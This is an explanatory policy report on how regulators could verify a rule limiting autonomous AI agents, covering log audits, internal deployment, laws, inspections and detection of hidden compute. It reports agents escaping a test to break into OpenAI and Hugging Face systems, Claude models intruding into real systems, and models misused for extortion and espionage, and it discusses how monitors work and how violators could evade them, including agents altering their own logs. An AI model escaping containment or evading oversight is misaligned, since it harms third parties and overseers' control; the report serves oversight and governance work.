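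OpenRouter's records cover many providers but contain no text. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average request grew from about 1,500 to more than 6,000 input tokens, mainly because of programming, and the share of traffic that ended in a tool call rose. Aubakirova and colleagues take both changes as evidence of a shift towards agents. Users submitting longer documents would also make requests longer, so the rise in tool calls is the stronger evidence.

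*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. The AI Agent Index website rates autonomy on five levels. It puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Agents for businesses are at 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them but at 3 to 5 once deployed, so an inspector who saw only the design stage would underrate their autonomy. Only 23 per cent of the developers had replied to the researchers by publication.

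| Source | Sample | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | 998,481 tool calls | Which calls belong to the same run, whether an action was real or part of a test, and any human review further on |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Interactive sessions of one product | Agents that customers build themselves |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Over 100 trillion tokens | The text of requests, and models that people run on their own machines |
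| Arya and colleagues | 121 million calls | The text of requests, and use outside four Microsoft products |
| Zheng and colleagues | 11.7 million requests over two weeks | Work that users do on other platforms |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | How customers use them, and anything that developers keep private |

### Five ways to audit a deployment

A verifier could go beyond these surveys by checking individual customers or providers. The table shows violations of a hypothetical tool-only rule that would limit how long a system may act without a person's decision and require approval of models and scaffolds.

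| Method | Record | Holder | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random log review | Text of requests and answers | Provider | A run that passes the limit with no human decision |
| Privacy-preserving classification | Labels that an AI model gives to requests or sessions | Provider, which passes totals to the verifier | Forbidden use, or more autonomous use than the provider declared |
| Customer identification | Legal name, payment details and stated purpose | Provider or reseller | A false identity, or use that does not fit the purpose |
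| Agent identifiers | A code on each request that names the agent, its operator and the run | Operator, register and whoever receives the request | A loop with no code, or a code without approval |
| Approved-scaffold check | Model, scaffold and traffic, with cryptographic commitments to each | Developer holds the data, verifier the commitments | Missing data, or output that the declared system would not produce |

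Random log review is more likely to find an agent running in a long loop if the reviewer samples calls rather than sessions, because the agent makes many calls in one session. Microsoft's chat product handled 104 million calls in 13.2 million sessions in one day. Suppose one of those sessions were an undeclared agent making 240 calls an hour around the clock, or 5,760 in the day. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would have less than one chance in a thousand of including it. A random sample of 10,000 calls would have about a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of the agent's calls, rising to 98 per cent if the reviewer drew a new sample each day for a week.

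The reviewer must then recognise the violation. A single call may contain the run's history up to that point, but a scaffold can shorten that history or divide a job into separate conversations. The March 2026 Anthropic Economic Index report notes that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as distinct tasks.

Osogami's limit on consecutive actions clearly defines a violation, but checking it requires a record of when a person stepped in. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. New users turn this off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A log without approvals may therefore come from a user who was watching closely or from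 one who was away. Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action because it adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since the requirement would slow down Claude Code, but the interruption rates do support its view that approvals are a poor measure of oversight.

**Privacy-preserving classification** lets an AI model read the logs so that people see only grouped results. To protect privacy, Anthropic's system leaves out any group of tasks with too few customers, so it could hide a forbidden agent that has only one customer. A verifier would need a separate procedure for rare cases, perhaps one in which a court or an agreed panel allows somebody to open the log.

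OpenRouter's arrangement has other gaps. It sorts about 0.25 per cent of requests by topic and reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each, which is less than half a per cent of the input in a typical call on Ant's platform. It also includes only customers who agree in return for a discount, so a customer with something to hide would decline.

**Customer identification** would help a provider connect several accounts to one company and ask what the company is doing. Payment details only partly identify customers. Aubakirova and colleagues used billing addresses to estimate where customers were, but warn that some pay through third parties or share an organisation's account. Resellers create the same problem on a larger scale, since the provider may see one customer where there are thousands. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first index of agents, included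 a field for whether developers check who their customers are.

**Agent identifiers** could help link separate API requests into one run, which Anthropic reports it has no reliable way to do. Anthropic cites 2024 work by Chan and colleagues that assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible. If every request from a run carried the same code, a provider could count the steps, and a website could tell which operator was responsible for a purchase. Someone running an undeclared agent would leave the code off, so identifiers would help expose such agents only indirectly, once honest operators used them so consistently that a long loop without one was a reason to investigate.

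Where the provider also runs the scaffold, such records can be almost complete. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud sessions run by GitHub's Copilot agent, 99.9 per cent of sessions record what started them. In 18 per cent, a developer had assigned the agent an issue, and in about 2 per cent the trigger was a failed automated workflow or an alert. But the dataset also contains a burst of 35,080 sessions over two weeks in late 2025, which a verifier could have mistaken for a surge in agent use. The burst apparently occurred because GitHub was logging review requests as agent sessions.

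**Approved-scaffold checks** go furthest. In Cankaya's design, the developer commits in advance to each model and scaffold and keeps a record of what its servers were doing at each moment. The secure evaluation facility re-executes a sample of the traffic recorded by the network taps, and also checks whether the model was on the approved list and the use was not on the forbidden list.

Cankaya treats missing data, or data that do not match the commitment, as an outright failure by the developer. If the data match but repeating the work gives a different output, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties investigate. They would have to agree on the procedure beforehand. Otherwise a cheating developer could pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, or a run of real malfunctions could destroy the agreement.

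Even this check would miss the customer who builds web shops, because the loop never ran in the data centre. The law could close this gap by requiring providers to host the scaffolds too and to refuse tool results from anywhere else. This would give the verifier a complete record of each run, but it would break the many ordinary programs that call a model from a company's own computers.

### What providers have caught, and when

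Providers have found autonomous misuse in their logs. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code in an extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations. In November 2025, it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for only a handful of decisions. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days establishing its extent while closing accounts and warning the targets. The group had targeted about thirty organisations and had already broken into a few.

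The logs were good enough to reconstruct how much the model had done by itself, which a verifier would want to know. They were less useful for prevention, since in both cases the damage had begun before the provider acted. Both cases were also easier to detect than a breach of a tool-only rule would be. Breaking into a computer is suspicious even when a person directs every step, and victims can confirm that it happened. An agent that competently runs a small company has no victims, and each of its requests may look like office work.

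Even when actions look criminal, a provider can be unsure whether they are real crimes. Some of the riskiest groups of actions in Anthropic's API sample looked like attempts to steal data. Anthropic believed many were security tests, but it could not tell from the calls whether the actions had real effects.

### Work that no single provider can see

A customer can split one job among several providers so that none of them sees the whole loop. For example, one provider's model could plan a web shop, another's could write the code and a third's could check it. A service like OpenRouter could see the whole job, but only if the customer sent every call through it. The providers could compare records, but they would have to share customer data with competitors. Alternatively, a verifier could collect the records. Agent identifiers would make it easy to match the records of customers who used them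 honestly.

A customer can also avoid providers. By late 2025, models with published weights handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, and anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and run it privately. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that they cannot see private use, which is probably most common for small models. Log audits therefore cover closed models much better than open ones. Under a tool-only rule, a regulator would have to decide whether a model is safe before its weights are published, because no deployment record will exist afterwards.

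Where logs do exist, reading them intrudes on privacy, because they contain source code, medical questions and business plans from people who have broken no rule. Even without the repetition, the agent's hour in the example comes to about 97,000 words, which would take a person more than six hours to read. AI models will therefore have to do most of the reading, and a false alarm may expose an innocent customer's files to a human inspector. Deleting logs after a few weeks would limit the harm from leaks and snooping, but it would also destroy the evidence before investigators could link a slow series of ordinary-looking requests to a single agent.

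## How could outsiders check a developer's internal use of agents?

A provider's customer logs don't cover its own use of its models, which is called internal deployment. The maker of the coding assistant could sell a product that only suggests lines of code, while internally running the same weights in a scaffold that lets the model write software, launch experiments and help train the next model. The company has more reason to run agents internally than to sell them, because faster research keeps it ahead of its rivals, and it can use models that nobody outside has seen.

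A tool-only rule that covered only products would leave all of this legal. Regulators of other dangerous technologies, such as pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, also restrict how companies handle them internally, before anything goes on sale.

### How much research do agents already lead?

The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

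IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its own research. Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Near the top of the scale, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

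A tool-only rule would have to specify which of these levels it forbids. Anthropic would have complied in August with a rule that banned only full autonomy, but about a quarter of its research would have violated a rule that also banned work that AI leads under supervision.

Outsiders can't easily judge the estimate, because Anthropic's own model supplied both the evidence and the ratings. An inspector could draw 300 of the 15,000 tasks at random and have people rate them, to estimate the share of AI-led tasks to within about five percentage points. This would show whether the model's ratings were too generous, but not whether the company had left tasks out of the 15,000.

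No one could read everything the agents do. Сизов reports in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (2026) that more than 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. According to IT之家, they made over a billion decisions that month, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and people read around 50 of them. Both systems look for dangerous actions, so they would be unlikely to flag an agent that competently improves the next model, as its operators asked.

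### What the law lets outsiders demand

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models that a developer uses only internally. The duties in the European Union's AI Act mostly apply to models that a company places on the market.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The published safety framework must cover it, and the state receives periodic summaries of risk assessments | The published safety framework must cover it | Largely exempt if the model serves purely internal processes or is still in research before release |
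| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay, for serious incidents |
| Independent audits | None required | None required | No annual audit, but the Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who assess or manage the gravest risks, and an anonymous internal channel | General employment law | The EU's general whistleblower directive |

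Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two state laws but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find things that a published framework leaves out. How much that would help a tool-only rule depends on what the auditor has to check, because an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own framework without finding out what its agents do.

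The details of these laws leave further gaps. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the coding company's model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵, would not count as one. The law's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, which may exclude the engineer who sets the agents to work. European law would cover the coding company's model because the company sells it, but might not cover a stronger model that the company kept for its own researchers.

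The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that neither California's law nor New York's requires disclosure specific to automated research. An inspector would first need to know which models a developer runs internally, what its agents have permission to do, and how often a person reviews the agents' work. None of the four laws appears to require developers to report any of this routinely.

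Bills before the US Congress would give outsiders some help in checking internal use. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover incidents involving internal models with a demonstrated ability to greatly speed up AI research. IFP wants companies to publish how much research they delegate to AI, but opposes requiring this by law. Voluntary figures may be enough to follow a trend, but they are a poor basis for a prohibition because a company in breach would have the most reason to withhold them.

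### When models under test broke into real systems

Outsiders relied on developers' own reports to learn about the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives further details of one incident, in which the company's agents escaped from a closed cybersecurity test. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

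Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case.

Most of what the public knows about these events came from the organisations that ran the tests. OpenAI announced its incident in July, and outside investigators such as METR examined the agents' behaviour only afterwards. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. One likely reason is that California's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only under conditions that this case may not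 have met.

In a later episode, the public learned of agents' behaviour from their target. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report of 13 November about agents that had tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website during another organisation's safety evaluation. The three events took place in October, so the report came between two and six weeks after them.

In all these cases, someone outside the company could have noticed, which gives a developer a reason to disclose first. Agents that do research on a company's own servers have no outside target, so if the coding company left them out of its declaration, there would be no outsider like Hugging Face or Epoch to contradict it.

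Developers have since tightened their own procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move to the next stage. Before and during staff use, the company tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. Models are trained without an internet connection, and researchers can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

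An inspector could use those stages by comparing the date of the review before staff use with the date an employee's account first called the model. If the call came first, the company broke its own procedure. But a researcher who lets an unreviewed model design and run experiments may still describe this as research, so an inspection would have to cover the first stage too.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Inspectors could request this as another dated document, but it would address whether the run is safe, and a company could have an excellent safety case for training an agent that a tool-only rule forbids.

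### Checking one record against another

An inspection of the coding company would start with six kinds of evidence. Each of them can be false, but a false entry in one should clash with something in another:

| Evidence | Possible false entry | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| List of internal models | The company omits its strongest model | Server records show chips loading weights that match no model on the list |
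| Access permissions | Agents may read code but not change it | The code history contains changes made from an agent's account |
| Computing allocated to each team | The company books its agents' work as customer service | Customers' bills cover far fewer tokens than the servers generated |
| Code-change records | An engineer appears as the author of an agent's work | An agent log contains the same edit, minutes earlier |
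| Agent logs | The company deletes the longest sessions | Finished code and completed experiments have no session behind them |
| Staff interviews | An engineer claims to read every change before approving it | The approval times are a few seconds apart |

An inspector would naturally begin with the computing records. Wheatley reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic calls computing one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Suppose that the coding company's servers generated 900 billion tokens in a month. Its customers paid for 600 billion, and the agent logs account for another 100 billion, which leaves 200 billion unexplained. The web shop agent in the earlier example produced 48,000 tokens an hour, so the unexplained tokens would be enough for about 5,800 such agents working day and night for a month. The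 company might reply that the tokens came from safety tests or from training on mathematics, and the inspector could then ask for those records.

This comparison works because different people and systems produce the records for different reasons. The finance department needs correct bills, and engineers need an accurate code history to find out what broke their software. Falsifying all these records consistently, every day, would take considerable effort and involve more people in the secret.

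The company owns all the records, so if it saw an inspection coming, it could still rewrite them to agree with each other. The verifier should therefore receive a cryptographic commitment to each record when the company creates it, and check samples of the records against data from network taps that the company does not control. An agent with permission to edit its own logs could also remove evidence without any employee's knowledge, so agents should be able to add to the logs but not alter existing entries.

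Even with complete and truthful records, inspectors would still have to judge how much people direct the agents. As with customers' agents, approvals are a poor measure of oversight. A company could call its agents closely supervised tools even if they choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, while a researcher approves each stage after a quick look. An inspector could test this claim by measuring how long people spend on approvals and how often they reject or change what the agents propose. A rejection rate near zero across thousands of changes may mean that the agents are excellent or that the reviewers are inattentive, but either way it suggests that people direct little of the work.

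### What inspectors have seen so far

The closest thing to such an inspection is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They took no payment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

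Access to confidential information affected what METR could conclude. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but by less than twofold. In a confidential version, it was less certain and called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded twofold, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect that.

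However, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A regulator enforcing a tool-only rule could let evidence be withheld from the public, but the regulator would need to see it.

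Outside evaluators have since gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

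NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that these assessors would have much less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to staff and none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

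Anthropic used Slack messages to find out which research tasks its staff were doing. Without Slack messages, an assessor at OpenAI could not fully repeat that exercise and would have to start from whatever list of tasks OpenAI provided.

These arrangements are also voluntary and designed to assess companies that cooperate. After METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff wrote that their practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. IFP proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation place staff inside the leading companies. Companies would find it harder to send away officials than invited reviewers, but the officials would need the skills to know which records to ask for next.

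### Whistleblowers and interviews

Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers and staff interviews among their six ways to verify an agreement. Both are fairly simple, have precedents and need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, because whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught.

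The number of people makes an enormous difference, by the same arithmetic as for sampling training records. The table gives the chance of at least one report within a year if the employees who know about a forbidden programme decide independently:

| Employees who know | If each has a 2% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

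A large research programme used to need hundreds of people, which helped verifiers because any of them might report a violation. If agents write the code, run the experiments and monitor the results, a company might need only a few staff who understand the programme's purpose, and it would choose them for their loyalty. Whistleblowing could therefore become less reliable as the forbidden agents improve.

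To report a violation, an employee must also recognise it. Someone who sees agents repairing software all day may regard it as normal office work, especially when the line between a tool and an agent is uncertain. A clear list of permitted models and scaffolds would help, because an employee can more easily check a name against a list than judge whether a system is autonomous. Baker and colleagues favour programmes in which staff report privately and only on a narrow range of matters, which would limit leaks of trade secrets. Employees who report are hardest to protect when the state runs the forbidden programme, because they would be accusing the authority that is supposed to protect them.

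Interviews can reach people who would never come forward. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 employees know about the agents. Interviewing 15 employees at random would have about a 37 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the company chooses whom the inspectors may meet, the chance could be zero.

Asking a developer's employees general questions is unlikely to reveal much. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it found that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The survey had these problems even though the employees had no evident reason to lie. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that it would be open to abuse.

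An inspector would probably learn more from interviewing engineers by bringing the records of their code changes. An engineer who wrote a change to the training software, or reviewed it properly, should be able to explain what problem it solved and why any earlier attempts failed. If several engineers cannot explain the changes recorded under their names, the inspector has a reason to check whether an agent made them.

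## How could a hidden agent programme be found?

Inspectors can conduct interviews and check records only if they already know which company to visit. A developer that intends to break a tool-only rule has good reason to do the forbidden work somewhere else. The verifier then has to search from outside, using trade figures, satellite images and informants.

If the maker of the coding assistant secretly decided to build an autonomous general agent, it could build a second data centre without declaring it, use spare chips in the data centre it has declared, or train an existing model further on a few chips.

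| Hidden work | AI chips | Power | Cost of chips | People who know | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large secret data centre | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | $3 billion | Hundreds | A year to build, then a month to perform 10²⁶ operations |
| Smaller secret data centre | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | $300 million | 50 to 100 | Up to a year to build, then three months to perform 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Secret work in a declared data centre | 2,000 of the site's 10,000 | 3 megawatts, already part of the site's load | Nothing extra | 10 to 50 | Three months to perform 6 × 10²⁴ |
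| Small project on an existing model | 16 | 22 kilowatts | $500,000 | About 5 | Two weeks to perform 7.8 × 10²¹ |

These are rough estimates for H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, with the chips' power doubled to cover cooling and other equipment. The staff numbers are guesses. The building time is based on xAI's Colossus 2, which took 12 months according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The last row uses Microsoft's recipe for turning a model with 4 billion weights into a desktop agent. A model six times as large would need about twelve weeks, and longer if the simulated desktops were slow.

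According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's first Colossus needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households. At that rate, the large secret data centre would use as much electricity as about 117,000 households, and the small project would use as much as about 19. The small project's power use would not give it away, and the MIRI draft would not require its owner to declare its 16 chips. Secret work in a declared data centre can't be seen from outside either, but inspectors there can use telemetry, network taps and the company's own records.

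The small project depends on a capable model that somebody else has trained, and its 16 chips can run only a limited number of copies of the finished agent.

### Buildings and power

Epoch AI maps the largest AI data centres using public evidence, including satellite images, building permits and local legal documents, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers find a site through news, images or earlier work, then study it in detail and estimate its power, computing capacity and cost.

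Cooling equipment is the best clue, because a building full of AI chips needs large chillers that are hard to hide. The number and size of the fans give an estimate of how much power the site uses, but TechSpot reports that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. A site that appears to use 140 megawatts might therefore use 280, enough for a second programme as large as the first.

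Official documents don't remove that uncertainty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with company announcements and found inconsistencies at both. In a country that publishes no permits, a foreign verifier would have little besides the images.

The smaller secret data centre might not need a new building. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus site opened as a conventional data centre in 2017 and switched to advanced AI in early 2025. Its power was to rise from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. An increase that large is conspicuous, but 10,000 chips would need only 14 megawatts, less than 5 per cent of what the site used before the switch. Epoch AI concentrates on the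 largest projects, so its map would probably not include a site that small.

Secrecy about a building is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Applied Digital refused to say where in the American South it was building a 430-megawatt data centre. A software company's blog, remio, attributes this to fear of local opposition. Applied Digital used to mine cryptocurrency, which needs the same power and cooling as AI, so someone looking at a satellite image could easily confuse the two.

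Grid operators can see a new load directly, but a rival state would have to learn of it through intelligence or the equipment market. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that waiting times for Chinese-made generators and transformers will lengthen mysteriously because China is diverting them to its own data centres. Ordinary demand would also lengthen waiting times. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that five American companies alone planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure.

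### How many chips can disappear?

A verifier could in principle track each AI chip from the factory, but experience with American export controls suggests this would be difficult. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of China's total and would fill 66 of the smaller secret data centres.

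Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is ever discovered. It used a range of 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and acknowledges that the evidence cannot establish the true share.

In the second-largest alleged case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest may have gone to China, or they may be somewhere Nvidia did not look. Customs records also do not match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might a difference in how the two countries record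 the origin of goods.

A treaty might stop this trade more effectively than export controls. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have had no reason to stop it, whereas under a treaty they would have promised to help. A government that ran the secret programme itself would obstruct enforcement instead.

A violator can also rent chips, so a verifier who traced every chip to a legitimate owner would still need to know who was using it. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies get around the export controls by using foreign cloud services. Nobody outside those services seems to know how much computing the companies rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* calls for rules that would make providers identify their customers.

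### Plan A and its missing 1.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is much more optimistic about tracking. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Both governments would station inspectors at chip factories, locate the existing chips, and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. The group estimates that the search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

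That estimate assumes that most chips are in data centres too large to hide and that sales records show where the rest are. It also assumes that the few companies that can design or make AI chips are all in countries that the United States or China can control, and that both governments cooperate with the search.

Even if the estimate is right, the missing 1.5 per cent is a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, so 1.5 per cent would have been about 330,000 at the end of 2025. Working together at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine days, compared with a month for the large secret data centre.

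The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it is worried about far more advanced AI. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team writes that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Monitoring would also make it hard for the project to use the best legally available AI systems for its research. The team puts the chance that such a project surpasses top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent, and the chance that the deal itself collapses or badly weakens by then at about 50 per cent. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it calls its model of covert projects a current best guess.

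A tool-only rule would forbid much weaker systems than that, including some that companies already know how to build. A violator with a hidden 1.5 per cent would need weeks or months to build those, not a decade.

Critics of Plan A also doubt that chips will remain the bottleneck. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter expected researchers to publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Defenders replied that the plan includes measures to slow such research, and that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. But Alexander concedes that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and a deal between states that don't trust each other becomes impossible.

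Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), assume that harder case, in which developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small sites too. They think satellites and spies can reveal the broad outline of a rival's investments in chips and power, but not reliably what its computers are doing. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort if they cooperated and installed the necessary hardware.

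Training spread over scattered sites has so far reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If the leading models take around 10²⁶ operations, 0.1 per cent is 10²³, which is thirteen times what Microsoft needed for its desktop agent. Assuming that a hidden programme could train at small sites may therefore be too pessimistic for superintelligence, but it is already realistic for agents.

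Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, asks what happens after a suspicious discovery. It points out that radar can detect a missile launch, and that each nuclear power knows the others have radar. It argues that evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like the opinion of a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. The essay also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes and would let governments read most of what people do with AI. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present, and that the plan could work with far more private use of AI than it now allows.

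### Signs of agent work

Everything described so far would reveal a large AI project of any kind. A verifier of a tool-only rule also needs signs that the project is training agents:

| Sign | Points to | Who could observe it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chips or unexplained orders | Large AI work | Manufacturers, customs officers, reporters | Resale, storage, or smuggling for ordinary business |
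| A large new electricity load | Large AI work | Grid operators, equipment suppliers | A factory or a cryptocurrency mine |
| New chillers and construction | Large AI work | Anyone with satellite images | A conventional data centre |
| AI researchers stop publishing | AI work of some kind | Other researchers | Trade secrecy |
| Purchases of training environments and task data | Agent work | The sellers | Safety tests of permitted tools |
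| Many ordinary servers running simulated computers | Agent work | Server makers, cloud companies | Software testing or web hosting |
| Recruitment of people to build simulated workplaces and grade long tasks | Agent work | Recruiters, job seekers, rivals | Training software for human staff |
| A product that does more than the declared model can | Agent work | Customers, independent testers | A better scaffold, or people doing the work behind the scenes |

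The signs of agent work are more specific but easier to miss. A violator would not need to buy environments or tasks. DeepSeek and Microsoft made their own, and Microsoft did so quite cheaply. Microsoft ran its simulated desktops on 70 ordinary servers, which would fit in a few racks. The millions of sandboxes that DeepSeek used would be harder to overlook.

The type of chip a developer buys is a poor guide to whether it is training agents. A large order for chips designed to run models doesn't rule out a training programme, because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate rollouts. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* makes this point about Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that can also support reinforcement learning and generate training data.

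A secret programme can sometimes be detected because its researchers stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Today, a similar halt in AI publications would be much weaker evidence, because AI companies keep a lot of ordinary research secret from competitors.

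An unexplained ability in a product is better evidence, since it shows what the hidden work has achieved. Customers might notice that a tool approved for suggesting lines of code now builds whole online shops overnight. But this evidence appears only after the agent exists, and only if the violator sells it or uses it in public, which a government building agents for its armed forces would not do.

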